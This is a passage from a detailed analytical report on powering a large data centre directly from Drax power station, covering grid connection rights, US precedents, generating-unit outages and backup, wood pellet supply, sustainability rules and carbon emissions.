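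With interruptible rights, the data centre could lose its main supply and its backup at the same time. If a Drax unit failed on a still winter evening, the data centre would draw on the grid just as the grid lost a large generator, and NESO might need to cut it off. How much this matters depends on how often the units stop and whether the tenant can pause its work. The industry told Ofgem that centres training AI models may be more flexible than those providing cloud services.

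Ofgem is also looking at connections whose capacity rises over several years, which would suit a project built in phases. Another idea is an "N-1 connection", which departs from the network's usual security standard. The customer would presumably accept losing its supply after a single network fault in return for connecting earlier. Ofgem is also considering compulsory cuts to data centre demand as a last resort, which may affect even data centres with firm connections.

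Gas would probably be the quickest backup to connect. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner put the usual wait for a gas connection at six to 24 months, compared with up to 15 years for electricity. But 500MW of gas plant would need its own planning and environmental permissions, and would make it harder to present the data centre as running on renewable power.

For a tenant that cannot tolerate interruptions, a sensible arrangement would be firm import rights for the computers that must stay on, interruptible rights for the rest, and batteries to cover the switch between power sources. The partners have not said which import rights they want.

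### Amazon and the Susquehanna nuclear plant

The best-known attempt at direct supply on this scale is in Pennsylvania. In March 2024 Talen Energy, the majority owner of the 2.5GW Susquehanna nuclear plant, sold Amazon a data centre campus next to the plant for $650m. It also agreed to supply the campus with up to 960MW without using the public network.

The plant's connection agreement allowed 300MW of demand on the site. PJM, which runs the grid in Pennsylvania and all or part of 12 other states, asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to approve an increase to 480MW. Two utility groups, Exelon and American Electric Power, objected. They argued that the data centre would still rely on the grid but avoid up to $140m a year in network costs, which other customers would have to pay.

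FERC rejected the change by two votes to one on 1 November 2024, and upheld its decision the following April. It found that PJM had not justified the special terms in the revised agreement. The ruling did not ban direct supply, and the existing 300MW remained in place.

In June 2025 Talen and Amazon announced a larger contract, for up to 1,920MW until 2042, under which the electricity would travel over the grid and Amazon would pay for its delivery. They planned to move the existing direct supply to this arrangement in spring 2026, after work on the transmission system.

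On 18 December 2025 FERC ruled that PJM's rules for customers beside power stations were inadequate, and ordered PJM to offer them new kinds of transmission service. A customer could reserve a fixed amount of firm supply from the grid, or accept supply that PJM could interrupt. Direct supply in PJM remained possible, but customers would have to state how much power they wanted from the network and pay for it. The US Energy Department had also asked FERC to consider national rules for large customers, so further rules were likely.

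Other technology companies avoided the dispute by using the grid from the start. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner cite Microsoft's agreement to buy the output of a reopened reactor at Three Mile Island, and Meta's deal to keep an Illinois nuclear plant running for another 20 years. In both cases the reactor feeds the grid, so the buyer's data centres can be elsewhere.

Little of the American legal argument applies to Drax. PJM needed FERC's approval because the proposed agreement departed from its standard terms. In Britain, the partners would have to deal with the connection code, the licensing rules and the consent clause in Drax's support contract. Ofgem would not hold the same kind of hearing on a single agreement. A nuclear plant also normally runs close to full power all year, so a customer with constant demand hardly changes how it operates. At Drax, such a customer would keep units running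 that the government expects to be off much of the time.

The dispute over backup does apply to Drax. A customer that expects power from the grid when its generator fails is using the grid even when its meter reads zero, and other customers will object if they have to pay for that. Ofgem already says that consumers on the wider network should not face higher costs because a developer builds its own connection. Drax is unlikely to obtain 500MW of firm backup without a similar argument over who pays for it.

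Drax could also use Amazon's solution and sell the units' output to phase two of the data centre through the grid. This would remove the need for a private cable and avoid most of the licensing questions, but the data centre would need grid import rights for its whole demand from the first day.

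## Running the generating units for a constant load

The station can easily produce enough electricity over a year for a 500MW data centre, but producing it without a break is harder. Every unit stops for maintenance and sometimes breaks down, and under the support contract the units that might take over will often be cold.

### How much more the station would generate

Cases A to D are calculations, with case A set at the support contract's annual cap. The last three rows show what the biomass units actually produced.

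| Case | Data centre, TWh | Grid, TWh | Station total, TWh | Load factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no direct supply | 0 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 27% |
| B: 500MW all year, on top of A | 4.4 | 6.1 | 10.5 | 46% |
| B with the data centre at 80% of its rated load | 3.5 | 6.1 | 9.6 | 43% |
| C: 500MW all year, taken out of A | 4.4 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 27% |
| D: 1GW after 2031, data centre alone | 8.8 | Not included | 8.8 | 39% |
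| Actual, 2024 | 0 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 64% |
| Actual, 2025 | 0 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 66% |
| Actual, first half of 2026 | 0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 62% |

Drax's *Full Year Results for the Twelve Months Ended 31 December 2025* (2026) gives the annual figures, which are a little higher than the 14TWh estimated from the station's market share. Drax's *Half year results for the six months ended 30 June 2026* (2026) shows almost the same output as in the first half of 2025. Drax had bought back some electricity it had already sold so that it could generate later in the year, when it expected higher prices.

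Even in case B, the station would produce 30 per cent less than it did in 2025. Running the data centre at a more realistic 80 per cent of its rating saves 0.9TWh. The difference between cases B and C matters far more, because the grid receives 6.1TWh in one and 1.7TWh in the other.

The seasonal caps make Case C more complicated than the table shows. In winter the data centre would leave 2.1TWh of supported output for the grid. In summer it would need about 0.4TWh more than the supported amount, so Drax would have to generate the extra without a top-up, and its total output for the year would be about 6.5TWh.

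In case D, the data centre alone would use more than the station will generate for the grid under the support contract. If Drax also kept sending 6.1TWh to the grid after 2031, it would generate 14.9TWh in total, almost exactly as much as in 2025.

### The summer difficulty

Drax's supported output in summer averages about 410MW, less than one unit can produce. Pocklington explained that the outline contract set no summer minimum for individual units so that Drax could choose how best to use them at such low output. It could leave one or two off for the whole season.

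A data centre needing 500MW would keep one unit running throughout. That unit would have 145MW to spare, and the other three could add 1,935MW, so the station could send at most 2,080MW to the grid. At that rate Drax would use up its supported summer output in about 870 hours. The other three units could be idle for the remaining 3,500 hours, or 80 per cent of the season.

Drax is unlikely to run all four units together that often. If it ran only one unit besides the data centre's at full power, its supported output would last about 2,300 hours. Even then, the data centre's unit would run alone for nearly half the summer.

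Winter is easier because the supported output is large enough to keep a second unit running all season if Drax wants to. Drax might prefer to run all four units in the hours when power prices are highest, which would leave the data centre's unit running alone for a little over half the winter.

### Planned and forced outages

In December 2025, Drax's *Trading Update* described the long-term aim as "around-the-clock renewable power directly to a data centre". No single generating unit can provide that, because engineers have to open up its boiler and turbine every few years for a major overhaul, which usually takes weeks and can take months. Drax had no major planned outage on its biomass units in 2025 and scheduled one for summer 2026, which it expected to finish in August. Across the group, Drax spent £104m on maintenance and similar items in 2025 and expected to spend about £130m in 2026.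 The difference of about £26m gives a rough idea of what an overhaul costs.

Planned outages should cause a 500MW data centre little trouble. Drax would know the dates long in advance and could start another unit, run the two together for a few hours and move the load across. It could also rotate the supply among the four units to spread the wear.

Staffing might be more difficult, because a unit that never stops needs a full crew every night of the year. Drax aims to cut its annual costs by more than £150m from 2027, compared with 2024, partly by reorganising to suit the new contract. Some of those savings presumably depend on the station running much less than it does now.

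Forced outages are the main problem. A leaking boiler tube or a faulty sensor can shut down, or "trip", a unit within seconds. A common measure of these outages is the forced outage rate. The *Monthly Availability Report December 2025* from EirGrid, the Irish grid operator, defines it as the percentage of time lost to faults divided by the percentage of time when the unit was not on a scheduled outage.

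Drax's summaries of its operations in 2025 and the first half of 2026 mention no forced outages at the biomass units, but they do not give a forced outage rate, and results announcements are unlikely to mention short trips. The load factor of 66 per cent in 2025 shows only that the units were available for at least that share of the year's potential output, because Drax may have chosen to turn them down for much of the rest.

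Drax describes the 6TWh a year under its new contract as about 30 per cent of "baseload output", meaning what the station would produce if it ran as steadily as it could. That implies a baseload year of about 20TWh, or 88 per cent of the theoretical maximum, with the other 12 per cent lost to maintenance and faults. Because Drax's percentage is rounded, the 88 per cent is only a rough indication, but it is believable for an old steam plant.

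If planned work takes 8 per cent of the year and faults take 4 per cent, the forced outage rate is 4 divided by 92, or 4.3 per cent. A data centre relying on a single unit would then lose its supply to faults for about 350 hours a year, whereas commercial data centres commonly aim for less than two hours.

Having a second unit already running greatly reduces the time without supply. If faults at the two units were independent, both would be out for about 0.2 per cent of the time, or 17 hours a year. With three units, all would be out for less than one hour a year. These estimates are too low because the units share cooling water, wood-handling equipment and site connections, and one failure in any of these could stop several units at once.

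Such a failure occurred recently at Cruachan, Drax's pumped-storage hydroelectric station in Scotland. Equipment belonging to the local network company failed in late December 2025 and cut off two of the four units. In July 2026 Drax expected the connection to return in 2027, so the outage will last at least a year. Drax has used the time for upgrade work it had already planned on the two units, but a customer depending on them would have needed another source of electricity.

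After a similar failure at Drax, the generators and the private cable to the data centre might still work, but the site would have lost the grid that normally steadies its frequency and provides its backup. Drax is considering using grid power to spin the turbines of its closed coal units, so that their weight helps to stabilise the system. This could soften sudden changes for a few seconds, but it would not replace a lost generator.

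### Starting a cold unit and turning down a hot one

If the data centre's unit trips while the others are off, Drax cannot start a replacement immediately. The boiler and turbine have thick metal parts that can crack or distort if they heat unevenly, so operators warm them slowly. Large steam units typically need two or three hours to start after an overnight stop, and perhaps twelve after several days, though the times for Drax's own units may differ. Drax could shorten the start by keeping a spare unit warm, which would use some fuel or electricity.

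Operators also cannot run a unit below its minimum stable output, because the flame in the boiler becomes unreliable. A reasonable working assumption for a converted coal unit is a minimum of half its full power, which would be about 320MW at Drax.

This minimum matters most when phase two opens, because developers usually fill a data centre in stages. If the first directly supplied halls needed only 100MW, the unit would still have to produce 320MW and send the other 220MW to the grid at all hours, including windy nights when there was little demand for it. These exports would total 1.9TWh a year. Drax would do better to leave those halls on grid supply until their demand was close to 320MW, provided the data centre had the import rights.

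Once the data centre is large enough, a generating unit's minimum output is less of a constraint. A 500MW data centre running at 80 per cent of capacity would draw 400MW, which one unit can supply comfortably. If the computers suddenly paused and demand fell to 200MW, the unit would have to export at least 120MW or shut down.

### Covering a sudden failure

A trip would leave the data centre 500MW short. It could draw all of this from the grid if it had enough import rights. Without them, the partners would have to arrange their own cover until another unit was running. If that unit started cold, they might have to replace 500MW for twelve hours, or 6,000MWh.

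**A second unit at part load** would shorten the gap from hours to minutes. Each unit would have to run at the assumed minimum of 320MW, rather than at half of the 500MW load, and the surplus 140MW would go to the grid. If one unit failed, the data centre would be 180MW short until the other raised its output to 500MW. At 10MW a minute, a plausible rate for a large steam unit, that would take 18 minutes, and a battery would need to deliver less than 30MWh in that time.

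The surplus would be about 1.2TWh a year. It would not have to raise the station's total output, since Drax could count it as part of the 6.1TWh it already expects to send to the grid. But in summer it would use up a third of the supported amount at a steady rate, whereas the contract rewards Drax for saving that output for hours when electricity is expensive. Steam units also burn more fuel per megawatt-hour at part load.

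This arrangement could provide reserve power for Britain's grid. Two hot units producing 640MW between them could raise their output by up to 650MW fairly quickly, which a cold unit cannot do. But if Drax sold all of that reserve to the grid operator, neither unit would have spare capacity to cover the other's failure.

Batteries alone could respond almost instantly, but bridging a cold start would take a very large number of them. Drax's April 2026 *Trading Update* put the company's planned battery portfolio at about 710MW, storing about 1.8GWh, enough to supply a 500MW data centre for 3.6 hours. None of it would be much use for this purpose, because the three projects Drax has bought are elsewhere, at Marfleet, Neilston and East Kilbride, and other companies own the rest.

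Those three projects give a rough guide to cost. Drax agreed to pay £157m for 260MW of batteries, which should store about 0.5GWh, a figure obtained by subtraction from the portfolio total. At the same price, three hours of cover for 500MW would cost about £470m, and twelve hours would cost £1.9bn.

On-site engines or gas turbines could run for as long as they had fuel. A typical data centre diesel generator produces two or three megawatts, so the site would need about 200. Gas turbines can be much larger. Drax's new plant at Hirwaun in South Wales has a capacity of 299MW, and two plants of that size would more than meet the data centre's demand. The power station already has three small gas turbines from its earlier years, but in March 2026 Drax provisionally committed them to the capacity market for the year from October 2029.

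**Cutting the computing load** requires the least equipment. AI training software regularly saves its progress, so after a failure the operator loses the work done since the last save and the time that the machines stand idle. Batteries lasting a few minutes would allow an orderly stop.

At the project's estimated £20m per megawatt, 500MW of data centre would cost £10bn, or about £230,000 an hour if written off over five years. That is several times the £40,000 that an hour's electricity (500MWh) would cost at £80 per megawatt-hour. Leaving the data centre idle for twelve hours would waste about £2.7m.

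Ten such pauses a year would cost £27m, which is still much less than the annual cost of a £1.9bn battery, at more than £125m before interest if spread over 15 years. A tenant that only trained models might accept the pauses, but one selling cloud services would also be breaking promises to its customers.

The partners could back up the data centre with a combination of grid power, short-duration batteries and an agreement to pause some of the computing when the grid is short of power. In winter, Drax will often have a second unit running for the grid, which could take over much of the data centre's load if the first one failed. In summer it usually will not, but national demand is lower then, so the grid should more often be able to spare 500MW for half a day. This arrangement would be far cheaper than a second power station on the site, but it depends on the right to import power from the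 grid and a tenant willing to pause computing, and the partners have yet to announce either.

### Is the capacity "underutilised"?

The generation capacity that Gardiner advertised as "existing and underutilised" is currently hard to call underused, since Drax described 2025 as a record year for the station.

From April 2027 the description will be fair, at least on annual totals. Case A leaves about 14TWh spare of the roughly 20TWh the station could produce in a steady year, and Case B would use less than a third of that spare output.

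The claim is much weaker for the hours when electricity is scarce. In its half-year results, Drax told investors that under the new contract it would "dispatch up to 2.6GW in line with system needs", which is the full output of all four units. With 500MW going to the data centre, it could dispatch at most about 2.1GW to the grid, unless the data centre stopped or drew power from elsewhere.

Such hours also come in summer. In September 2026 Drax reported that it had added 0.3TWh of sales since late July, at an average of £176 per megawatt-hour, while adjusting its output to meet demand in a heatwave. Some of that came from its hydro stations, but it still shows that a unit idle in July can be worth a good deal to Drax in August. Drax would give up part of that opportunity if it signed a long-term contract with a data centre.

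The data centre would also need more generating capacity running than it used. While a second unit ran as backup, 1,290MW of capacity would be serving a 500MW load, although Drax could still sell some of the difference. If demand were 1GW, three units could share the load at about 333MW each, just above their assumed minimum output, and any two could supply it if the third failed. Drax could leave only the fourth unit cold, and whenever one of the four was being overhauled, the other three would all have to run.

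## Supplying the wood pellets

Drax burns about half a tonne of wood pellets for every megawatt-hour it generates, and most of the pellets are shipped across the Atlantic. The company is preparing to burn far less wood from April 2027. Supplying a data centre directly would reverse much of that reduction.

### Tonnes per megawatt-hour

Drax's *Annual report and accounts 2025* (2026) states that the station burned 7.74 million tonnes (Mt) of biomass in 2025 and generated 14.98TWh from it. This works out at 0.517 tonnes per megawatt-hour. A tonne of pellets holds roughly 4.8MWh of heat, so the units turned about 40 per cent of the heat into electricity, which is normal for large steam plant of this age. Supplying a data centre should take about the same amount of pellets per megawatt-hour, although frequent starts or long spells at part load would increase it.

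| Case | Output, TWh | Pellets, Mt a year | Share of 2025 burn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual, 2025 | 15.0 | 7.7 | 100% |
| Support cap alone | 6.1 | 3.2 | 41% |
| 500MW data centre alone | 4.4 | 2.3 | 29% |
| Support cap plus 500MW | 10.5 | 5.4 | 70% |
| 1GW data centre alone | 8.8 | 4.5 | 59% |
| 1GW plus 6.1TWh for the grid, after 2031 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 99% |

Every row except the first is a calculation. A 500MW data centre that averaged 80 per cent of its rating would need 1.8Mt of pellets rather than 2.3Mt.

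Biofuelwatch, which opposes the station, uses similar numbers in its campaign briefing *Drax* (2026). It gives 7.5Mt of wood pellets for 2025, which is Drax's total minus about 0.2Mt of non-woody biomass. It estimates that the supported output from 2027 will need 3.2Mt, the same as in the table. Biofuelwatch also estimates that making 7.5Mt of pellets takes around 15Mt of freshly cut wood, because fresh wood contains so much water. On that basis, a 500MW data centre would need about 4.5Mt of fresh wood a year, more than 40 per cent of what the UK harvests, though much of the raw material is sawdust and other sawmill waste.

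### The figure attributed to NRDC

The Action Network petition against the November partnership attributes a larger estimate to the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a US environmental group. According to the petition, NRDC found that a 1GW data centre would need 4.9Mt of wood a year and release "an additional 8.6 million tonnes of carbon annually".

The campaigners quote these totals without giving the assumptions behind them. The 8.6Mt must be carbon dioxide, because 4.9Mt of wood cannot contain 8.6Mt of carbon. The wood must be dried pellets, because the same weight of fresh wood would release roughly half as much carbon dioxide. Pellets are a little under half carbon, and each tonne of carbon becomes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so burning 4.9Mt of them would release about 8.6Mt. The estimate therefore seems to cover emissions from burning the pellets, with nothing deducted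 for trees growing back and little or nothing added for transport.

NRDC's wood figure is 8 per cent above the 4.5Mt calculated here. NRDC may have allowed for cooling on top of 1GW of computers, or used a slightly less efficient station. It may also have assumed a bigger site. Harrison-Broninski put Drax's ambition at 1.2GW, and a site of that size running at 90 per cent would need almost exactly 4.9Mt. These explanations are guesses, but the gap is small enough that NRDC's estimate is credible for continuous operation at around a gigawatt.

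NRDC's 4.9Mt can only be "additional" to a future level of consumption lower than the 7.7Mt burned in 2025. Adding it to the 2025 figure gives 12.6Mt, enough for 24TWh, which is more than the four units could produce at full power all year. If Drax were still generating 6.1TWh for the grid after 2031, a gigawatt data centre would bring its consumption back to about 8Mt on NRDC's figure, slightly more than in 2025. If Drax would otherwise close, all 4.9Mt would be additional, but the station would still burn over a third less than it does today.

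Ian Gregory, a political consultant who opposes the subsidy, made a similar claim about an earlier period. In evidence to a House of Lords committee in April 2025, he assumed that private supply to data centres would keep wood-burning at its current rate throughout the 2027–2031 support contract. If direct supply were limited to 500MW and the station also generated up to the support cap, it would burn at most about 5.4Mt, unless Drax sold more electricity on the open market.

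### From the forest to the station

Three-quarters of the station's fuel in 2025 came from the United States, almost all of it from the South.

| Origin | Mt used at Drax in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.81 | 75% |
| Canada | 0.90 | 12% |
| Latvia | 0.86 | 11% |
| Everywhere else | 0.16 | 2% |

Sawmill and other wood-industry residues made up 45 per cent of the total. Another 35 per cent was low-grade roundwood, meaning logs that sawmills reject or cannot use, and 15 per cent was thinnings, which are trees that foresters remove to give the others room. Half the fuel therefore came straight from the forest as logs and small trees. In Latvia the share of low-grade roundwood was 85 per cent.

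If Drax needed more pellets for the data centre, the extra wood would probably contain more roundwood and thinnings than the 2025 average. Sawmills produce sawdust in proportion to the timber they sell, so higher demand for pellets would not lead them to produce more of it.

Lorries take the wood to a mill, which dries it, grinds it and presses it into pellets. Drax's own 14 mills can make about 5Mt of pellets a year, an average of 0.36Mt each. A 500MW data centre would need the output of about six average mills.

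The pellets then go by rail or road to a port, by bulk carrier to Britain and by train to the power station. On the reasonable assumption that a ship carries 50,000 tonnes and a train 1,700, the data centre would need a ship every eight days and nearly four trains a day. At the same load per train, the whole station needed about twelve trains a day in 2025. The route can physically carry fuel for a 500MW data centre, as long as Drax does not give up too much of its port and rail capacity after April 2027.

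The station has four storage domes, each able to hold 80,000 tonnes of pellets. Full domes would power a 500MW data centre for 51 days, or run all four units at full power for only ten days.

The domes are too small to even out the seasonal demand for pellets under the support contract. Generating up to the cap would take about 2.2Mt of pellets in winter and 0.9Mt in summer. If the mills delivered the same amount every month, Drax would need about 0.65Mt in store by the start of winter, twice what the domes can hold. It will have to vary its deliveries, keep pellets elsewhere or sell some in summer. A data centre would use about 1.1Mt more in each season. This steady demand would suit the mills, but it would not reduce the stock Drax needs for the grid in winter.

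Drax might also have to decide whether to prioritise the grid or the data centre when wood runs short. The published summary of the support contract's relief for fuel disruptions does not cover cases where Drax misses its grid obligations while still burning wood to supply the data centre. The government could settle this when it decides whether to consent to direct supply.

### Shrinking supply and the 2027–2031 contracts

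Drax has been reducing pellet production as it prepares to burn less. In 2025 it closed two small mills in the US South and moved their production to larger plants nearby. It also decided to close its mill at Williams Lake in British Columbia. It has paused a new plant at Longview, in Washington State. The Chemical Engineer reported that Drax expected no investment in pellet production in the "short or medium term".

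The Canadian business is in more difficulty than the American one. It sells mainly to Asia under old contracts, and in its February results Drax (2026) described a "more challenging outlook" for it. In April 2026 Drax was still reviewing what to do with the Canadian operations. Whatever it decides, its own Canadian mills will stop supplying the power station in April 2027. The station could still receive pellets from other Canadian producers, and Drax increased its purchases of these from eastern Canada in 2025.

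From then on, Drax expects the station to use about 2Mt of pellets a year from the company's own mills in the US South, plus some from outside suppliers. Those suppliers would provide a little over 1.1Mt a year at the support cap and about 0.6Mt at the generation floor.

In its September 2026 update, Drax said it had "substantively contracted all external volumes required" for the station during the support contract, which runs from April 2027 to March 2031. Although the wording is broad enough to include fuel for a data centre, Drax probably still has to buy that fuel. A 500MW data centre would triple the amount of wood the station needs from outside suppliers, to about 3.4Mt a year, and in September Drax had neither the government's consent for direct supply nor a tenant. Committing to buy that much wood for an optional project would have been reckless. The contracts may let Drax increase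 its orders, but it has not announced any such right.

Pellets should be available, at least initially. Cutting Drax's consumption from 7.7Mt to 3.2Mt a year frees about 4.5Mt, twice what a 500MW data centre would need and about as much as a 1GW one would. But most of this wood comes from other companies' mills. Some will find buyers in Asia or Europe, and others may close, as three of Drax's own have. If phase two started in 2030 rather than 2028, the mills would have had nearly three years to find other buyers or close.

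Drax has little of its own pellet production left to divert to the power station. About 99 per cent of the American pellets it made or bought in 2025 already went there. It sent 1.9Mt of Canadian pellets to other customers, but existing contracts cover much of this, and Drax might sell the Canadian mills.

A supplier asked to reopen or build a mill would want a contract lasting many years. Such long commitments concern Pippa Heylings, a Liberal Democrat MP, who told Byline Times that projects like the data centre could "lock in demand for wood pellet power generation" far into the future (*Keir Starmer's Government Allows UK's Biggest Polluter to Power AI*, 2026). Fuel contracts for the data centre could outlast the support contract, since its largest phase is planned for after 2031.

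### The rules on sustainable wood

The support contract tightens three rules on biomass. All of it must come from sustainable sources, compared with at least 70 per cent of the woody biomass today. The contract requires lower emissions from harvesting, processing and transporting the biomass. Drax cannot collect support payments for wood from old-growth forest or from primary forest, which people have never logged on any scale.

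To count legally as "sustainable", the wood must meet land criteria on legal harvesting, biodiversity and keeping the forest productive. Drax reports monthly on its fuel and pays for an independent audit each year. It relies heavily on the Sustainable Biomass Program, a certification scheme for the industry, which covered 99.9 per cent of the woody biomass the station used in 2025. Biofuelwatch objects that the criteria in effect test whether a wide region is growing more wood than it loses, and that this is little evidence of the effect on the climate or on any particular forest.

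The new emissions limit will make little practical difference. It is 36.6g of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule of electricity, or about 132kg per megawatt-hour, down from 180kg now. Drax's average in 2025 was 87kg, partly because it had replaced diesel with vegetable oil on its British trains. Palgrave, in *Submission from Robert Palgrave on the draft Contracts for Difference*, asked why the government would introduce a limit that Drax already met. DESNZ replied that the limit matched international best practice, and did not dispute that Drax already met it. Individual shipments can have higher emissions than the average, but the average is well below the new limit.

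Sources disagree about whether these rules apply to electricity sold to a data centre. Byline Times reported that the data centre plan "sidesteps sustainability standards entirely". Five months earlier, however, Shanks (2025) had told Parliament that the contract would require "all of Drax's generation" to meet the stronger standards, including the use of 100 per cent sustainable biomass. His written answer, *Drax Group*, responded to a question about private data centres and the grid. When Drax signed the contract, it also referred to all biomass used at the station.

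The minister's account is the better evidence for the 100 per cent rule. The newspaper cited no contract term to support its claim. It also said the first 100MW would bypass the grid, but Drax plans to supply that phase from the grid.

The protection for old forests is weaker. Both Shanks and Pocklington described it as excluding old-growth wood from support payments. If a data centre's electricity fell outside the cap, there would be no support payment to withhold, and old-growth wood could fuel the data centre as long as it passed the general sustainability test. Biofuelwatch, which has reason to argue otherwise, accepts that such wood does not breach the existing standards.

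Shanks also referred to "primary feedstocks" from these forests, an industry term that normally means logs and branches taken directly from the forest. Sawdust from a sawmill that cuts old-growth logs might therefore remain eligible even for support.

Enforcement has the same weakness. If a consignment breaks the rules, the LCCC can revoke the support for all the electricity generated from it. A 50,000-tonne shipload produces about 97,000MWh, so Drax would lose nearly £7m at the £71 top-up used as an example earlier, but nothing if the electricity were unsupported. The LCCC would still have the right to terminate, but it would be reluctant to do so with a station it was paying to keep available.

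Pellets from different shipments also mix in storage, so matching a shipment to the electricity it produces is partly an accounting exercise. Drax might therefore be able to assign its less acceptable wood to the data centre and keep the rest for supported output. It has given no sign of planning this, and its sourcing policy explicitly covers pellets used to power data centres, though Drax can change that policy. A lawyer advising on the plan should check how the signed contract allocates consignments. The government could remove the doubt by applying all three rules to the data centre as a condition of consent.

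None of these contract rules would apply after March 2031, when the data centre would be at its largest. UK law would still prohibit illegally harvested timber. The government has proposed a common sustainability framework for future biomass schemes, but it might not cover an unsubsidised private sale. A tenant could require equivalent standards in its own contract, and a technology company with climate targets probably would.

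### Disputes over the forests

The longest-running dispute concerns British Columbia. Biofuelwatch cites BBC investigations from 2022 onwards that found Drax taking wood from primary and old-growth forests. It also reports that in early 2026 campaigners found piles of subalpine fir, some of it 250 years old, awaiting delivery to the company's mill at Smithers. Drax says that 85 per cent of its Canadian fibre in 2025 was sawmill residue and the rest was forest residue, a category in which it includes low-grade logs. It argues that using this material is better than burning it at the roadside, and points to provincial laws that protect important forests.

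These positions are closer than they sound, because a log can come from a very old tree and still be too poor in quality for a sawmill. The dispute is over whether anyone should cut such trees at all.

The dispute will matter less to the power station once Drax's own Canadian mills stop supplying it. Canada already supplies less of the wood than Biofuelwatch suggests. Biofuelwatch's briefing attributes around 25 per cent of the wood burned in 2025 to Canada, 75 per cent to the United States and 12 per cent to the Baltic states, which adds up to about 112 per cent. Canada's share was 12 per cent according to Drax's tonnages.

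Biofuelwatch objects to the clearcutting of native forests in the US South and their replacement with pine plantations. It says the region has lost about 15 million hectares of natural forest since 1953. Drax began making pellets there only in 2015, so most of that loss must have other causes, but demand for pellets could still encourage more. Drax replies that it does not own or manage the forests, that thinning produces better timber, and that what it calls "regeneration harvests" imitate storms and fires by letting in light for new trees. This argument now matters more for a data centre, because any large increase in supply would probably come from the South.

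Regulators have also examined what Drax has said about its wood. Ofgem closed an investigation in August 2024, and Drax paid £25m after accepting its findings on sustainability reporting. Ofgem found no evidence that Drax had received subsidies incorrectly, according to DESNZ, but it required an independent audit of the company's supply-chain data for 2023–24. In August 2025, the Financial Conduct Authority opened an investigation into Drax's past statements about sourcing and its annual reports for 2021 to 2023. It was still under way when Drax published its 2025 report, and Drax said it was co-operating.

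The 2025 tonnages come from Drax too. Bureau Veritas, an inspection company, gave the 7.74Mt total limited assurance, which involves less checking than a full audit. The total is probably sound, because it is consistent with the electricity generated and the fuel's heat content. The breakdown into residues, thinnings and low-grade logs is harder for outsiders to check, and most of the argument depends on that breakdown.

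### Pollution near the mills

Pellet mills emit dust, and drying wood releases volatile organic compounds, some of which are harmful to breathe. Biofuelwatch reports that mills in the US South are 50 per cent more likely to be in "environmental justice" communities, which are mostly non-white and often poor. It cites a Land and Climate Review investigation that counted more than 18,000 breaches of environmental limits by Drax in the United States by early 2026. In Mississippi the company has paid $2.725m in fines. The count shows little about how serious the breaches were, but the size of the fines suggests that some were more than clerical errors.

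The best-known case is Drax's Amite mill in Gloster, Mississippi. State regulators refused it a permit in April 2025, then unanimously reversed the decision that October after a two-day public hearing. Drax said that many residents had spoken in favour of the mill, alongside others who shared the views of Greater Green Gloster, a local group. Drax expected to receive the final permits in the first half of 2026 and said they would make its operations more transparent.

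British rules offer these communities little protection. Palgrave understood the subsidy rules to require Drax to respect the law in the country of harvest, and he asked DESNZ whether repeated breaches of American air pollution law meant it was failing to do so. The department answered that the wood must comply with the UK's timber regulations, which ban illegally harvested timber. It did not say that a mill's air pollution could make its pellets ineligible. So even if Drax complied fully with the support contract, it would be up to American regulators to control pollution from the mills. A 500MW data centre would require those mills, or others like them, to produce another 2.3Mt of pellets a year.

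## Carbon dioxide from the added generation

Burning 2.3Mt of pellets a year for a 500MW data centre would release about 4.1Mt of carbon dioxide. Britain's official accounts would include almost none of it, because they leave the country where the trees grew to count it. The net increase in atmospheric carbon dioxide would depend on the forest and on what would otherwise have powered the data centre.

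### Emissions at the chimney

Drax's *ESG Performance Report 2025* (2026) reports 14.1 million tonnes of "biogenic" carbon dioxide (from burning plant matter) for 2025. The energy think tank Ember, in *UK’s largest emitter Drax reports record emissions in 2025* (2026), attributes all of it to the power station. That makes the station the UK's largest source of carbon dioxide, with more than four times the emissions of Pembroke, the biggest gas-fired emitter. Ember calculates that the station emitted an average of 0.94 tonnes per megawatt-hour from 2020 to 2025.

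The rate used here, 0.94 tonnes per megawatt-hour, may be slightly too high because the 14.1Mt covers the whole company, including pellet mills that burn wood to dry their raw material. The carbon in the pellets burned at the station would produce about 13.6Mt, or 0.91 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Drax has also revised its total for 2024 from 13.3Mt to 13.9Mt. An error of a few per cent does not affect the comparisons here.

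Ember quotes 0.48 tonnes per megawatt-hour for gas, which looks high for the direct emissions of a modern plant. Burning natural gas releases about 0.2 tonnes per megawatt-hour of heat, so a combined-cycle plant that turns half the heat into electricity emits about 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour of electricity. A data centre might install simpler turbines and engines on site, which waste more heat and emit 0.5 tonnes or more.

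The British grid emitted roughly 0.12 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh in 2024 and should get cleaner. Baringa's *Value for money assessment of the low-carbon dispatchable CfD* (2025), a consultancy study that Drax commissioned, projects power sector emissions of 125Mt over the four years of the support contract. UK demand was 322TWh in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *UK renewables enjoy record year in 2025*. If demand stays at that level, the projected emissions average about 0.10 tonnes per MWh.

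| Source of electricity | Tonnes per MWh | 500MW all year (4.4TWh) | 1GW all year (8.8TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drax, at the chimney | 0.94 | 4.1Mt | 8.2Mt |
| Simple gas turbines or engines on site | 0.50 | 2.2Mt | 4.4Mt |
| Combined-cycle gas plant | 0.40 | 1.8Mt | 3.5Mt |
| Average British grid, 2027–31 | 0.10 | 0.4Mt | 0.9Mt |

The Action Network petition's figure of 8.6Mt for a gigawatt is within 5 per cent of the estimate here. The grid average slightly understates emissions because it counts those from burning wood as zero. Including Drax's chimney emissions would have raised the 2025 average by about 0.04 tonnes.

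Ember expects the station's emissions to fall to around 5.8Mt a year under the support contract, unless Drax generates more without subsidy. Supplying a 500MW data centre on top of the supported output would bring them back up to 9.9Mt.

### Why the official accounts show almost none of it

Countries report their emissions to the United Nations under guidelines from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Under these guidelines, a felled tree counts as a loss of carbon in the land-use accounts of the country where it grew. To avoid counting the same carbon twice in the global total, the British inventory counts the carbon dioxide from burning wood at Drax as zero. The UK Emissions Trading Scheme does the same, so Drax, unlike a gas plant, does not have to buy allowances for these emissions.

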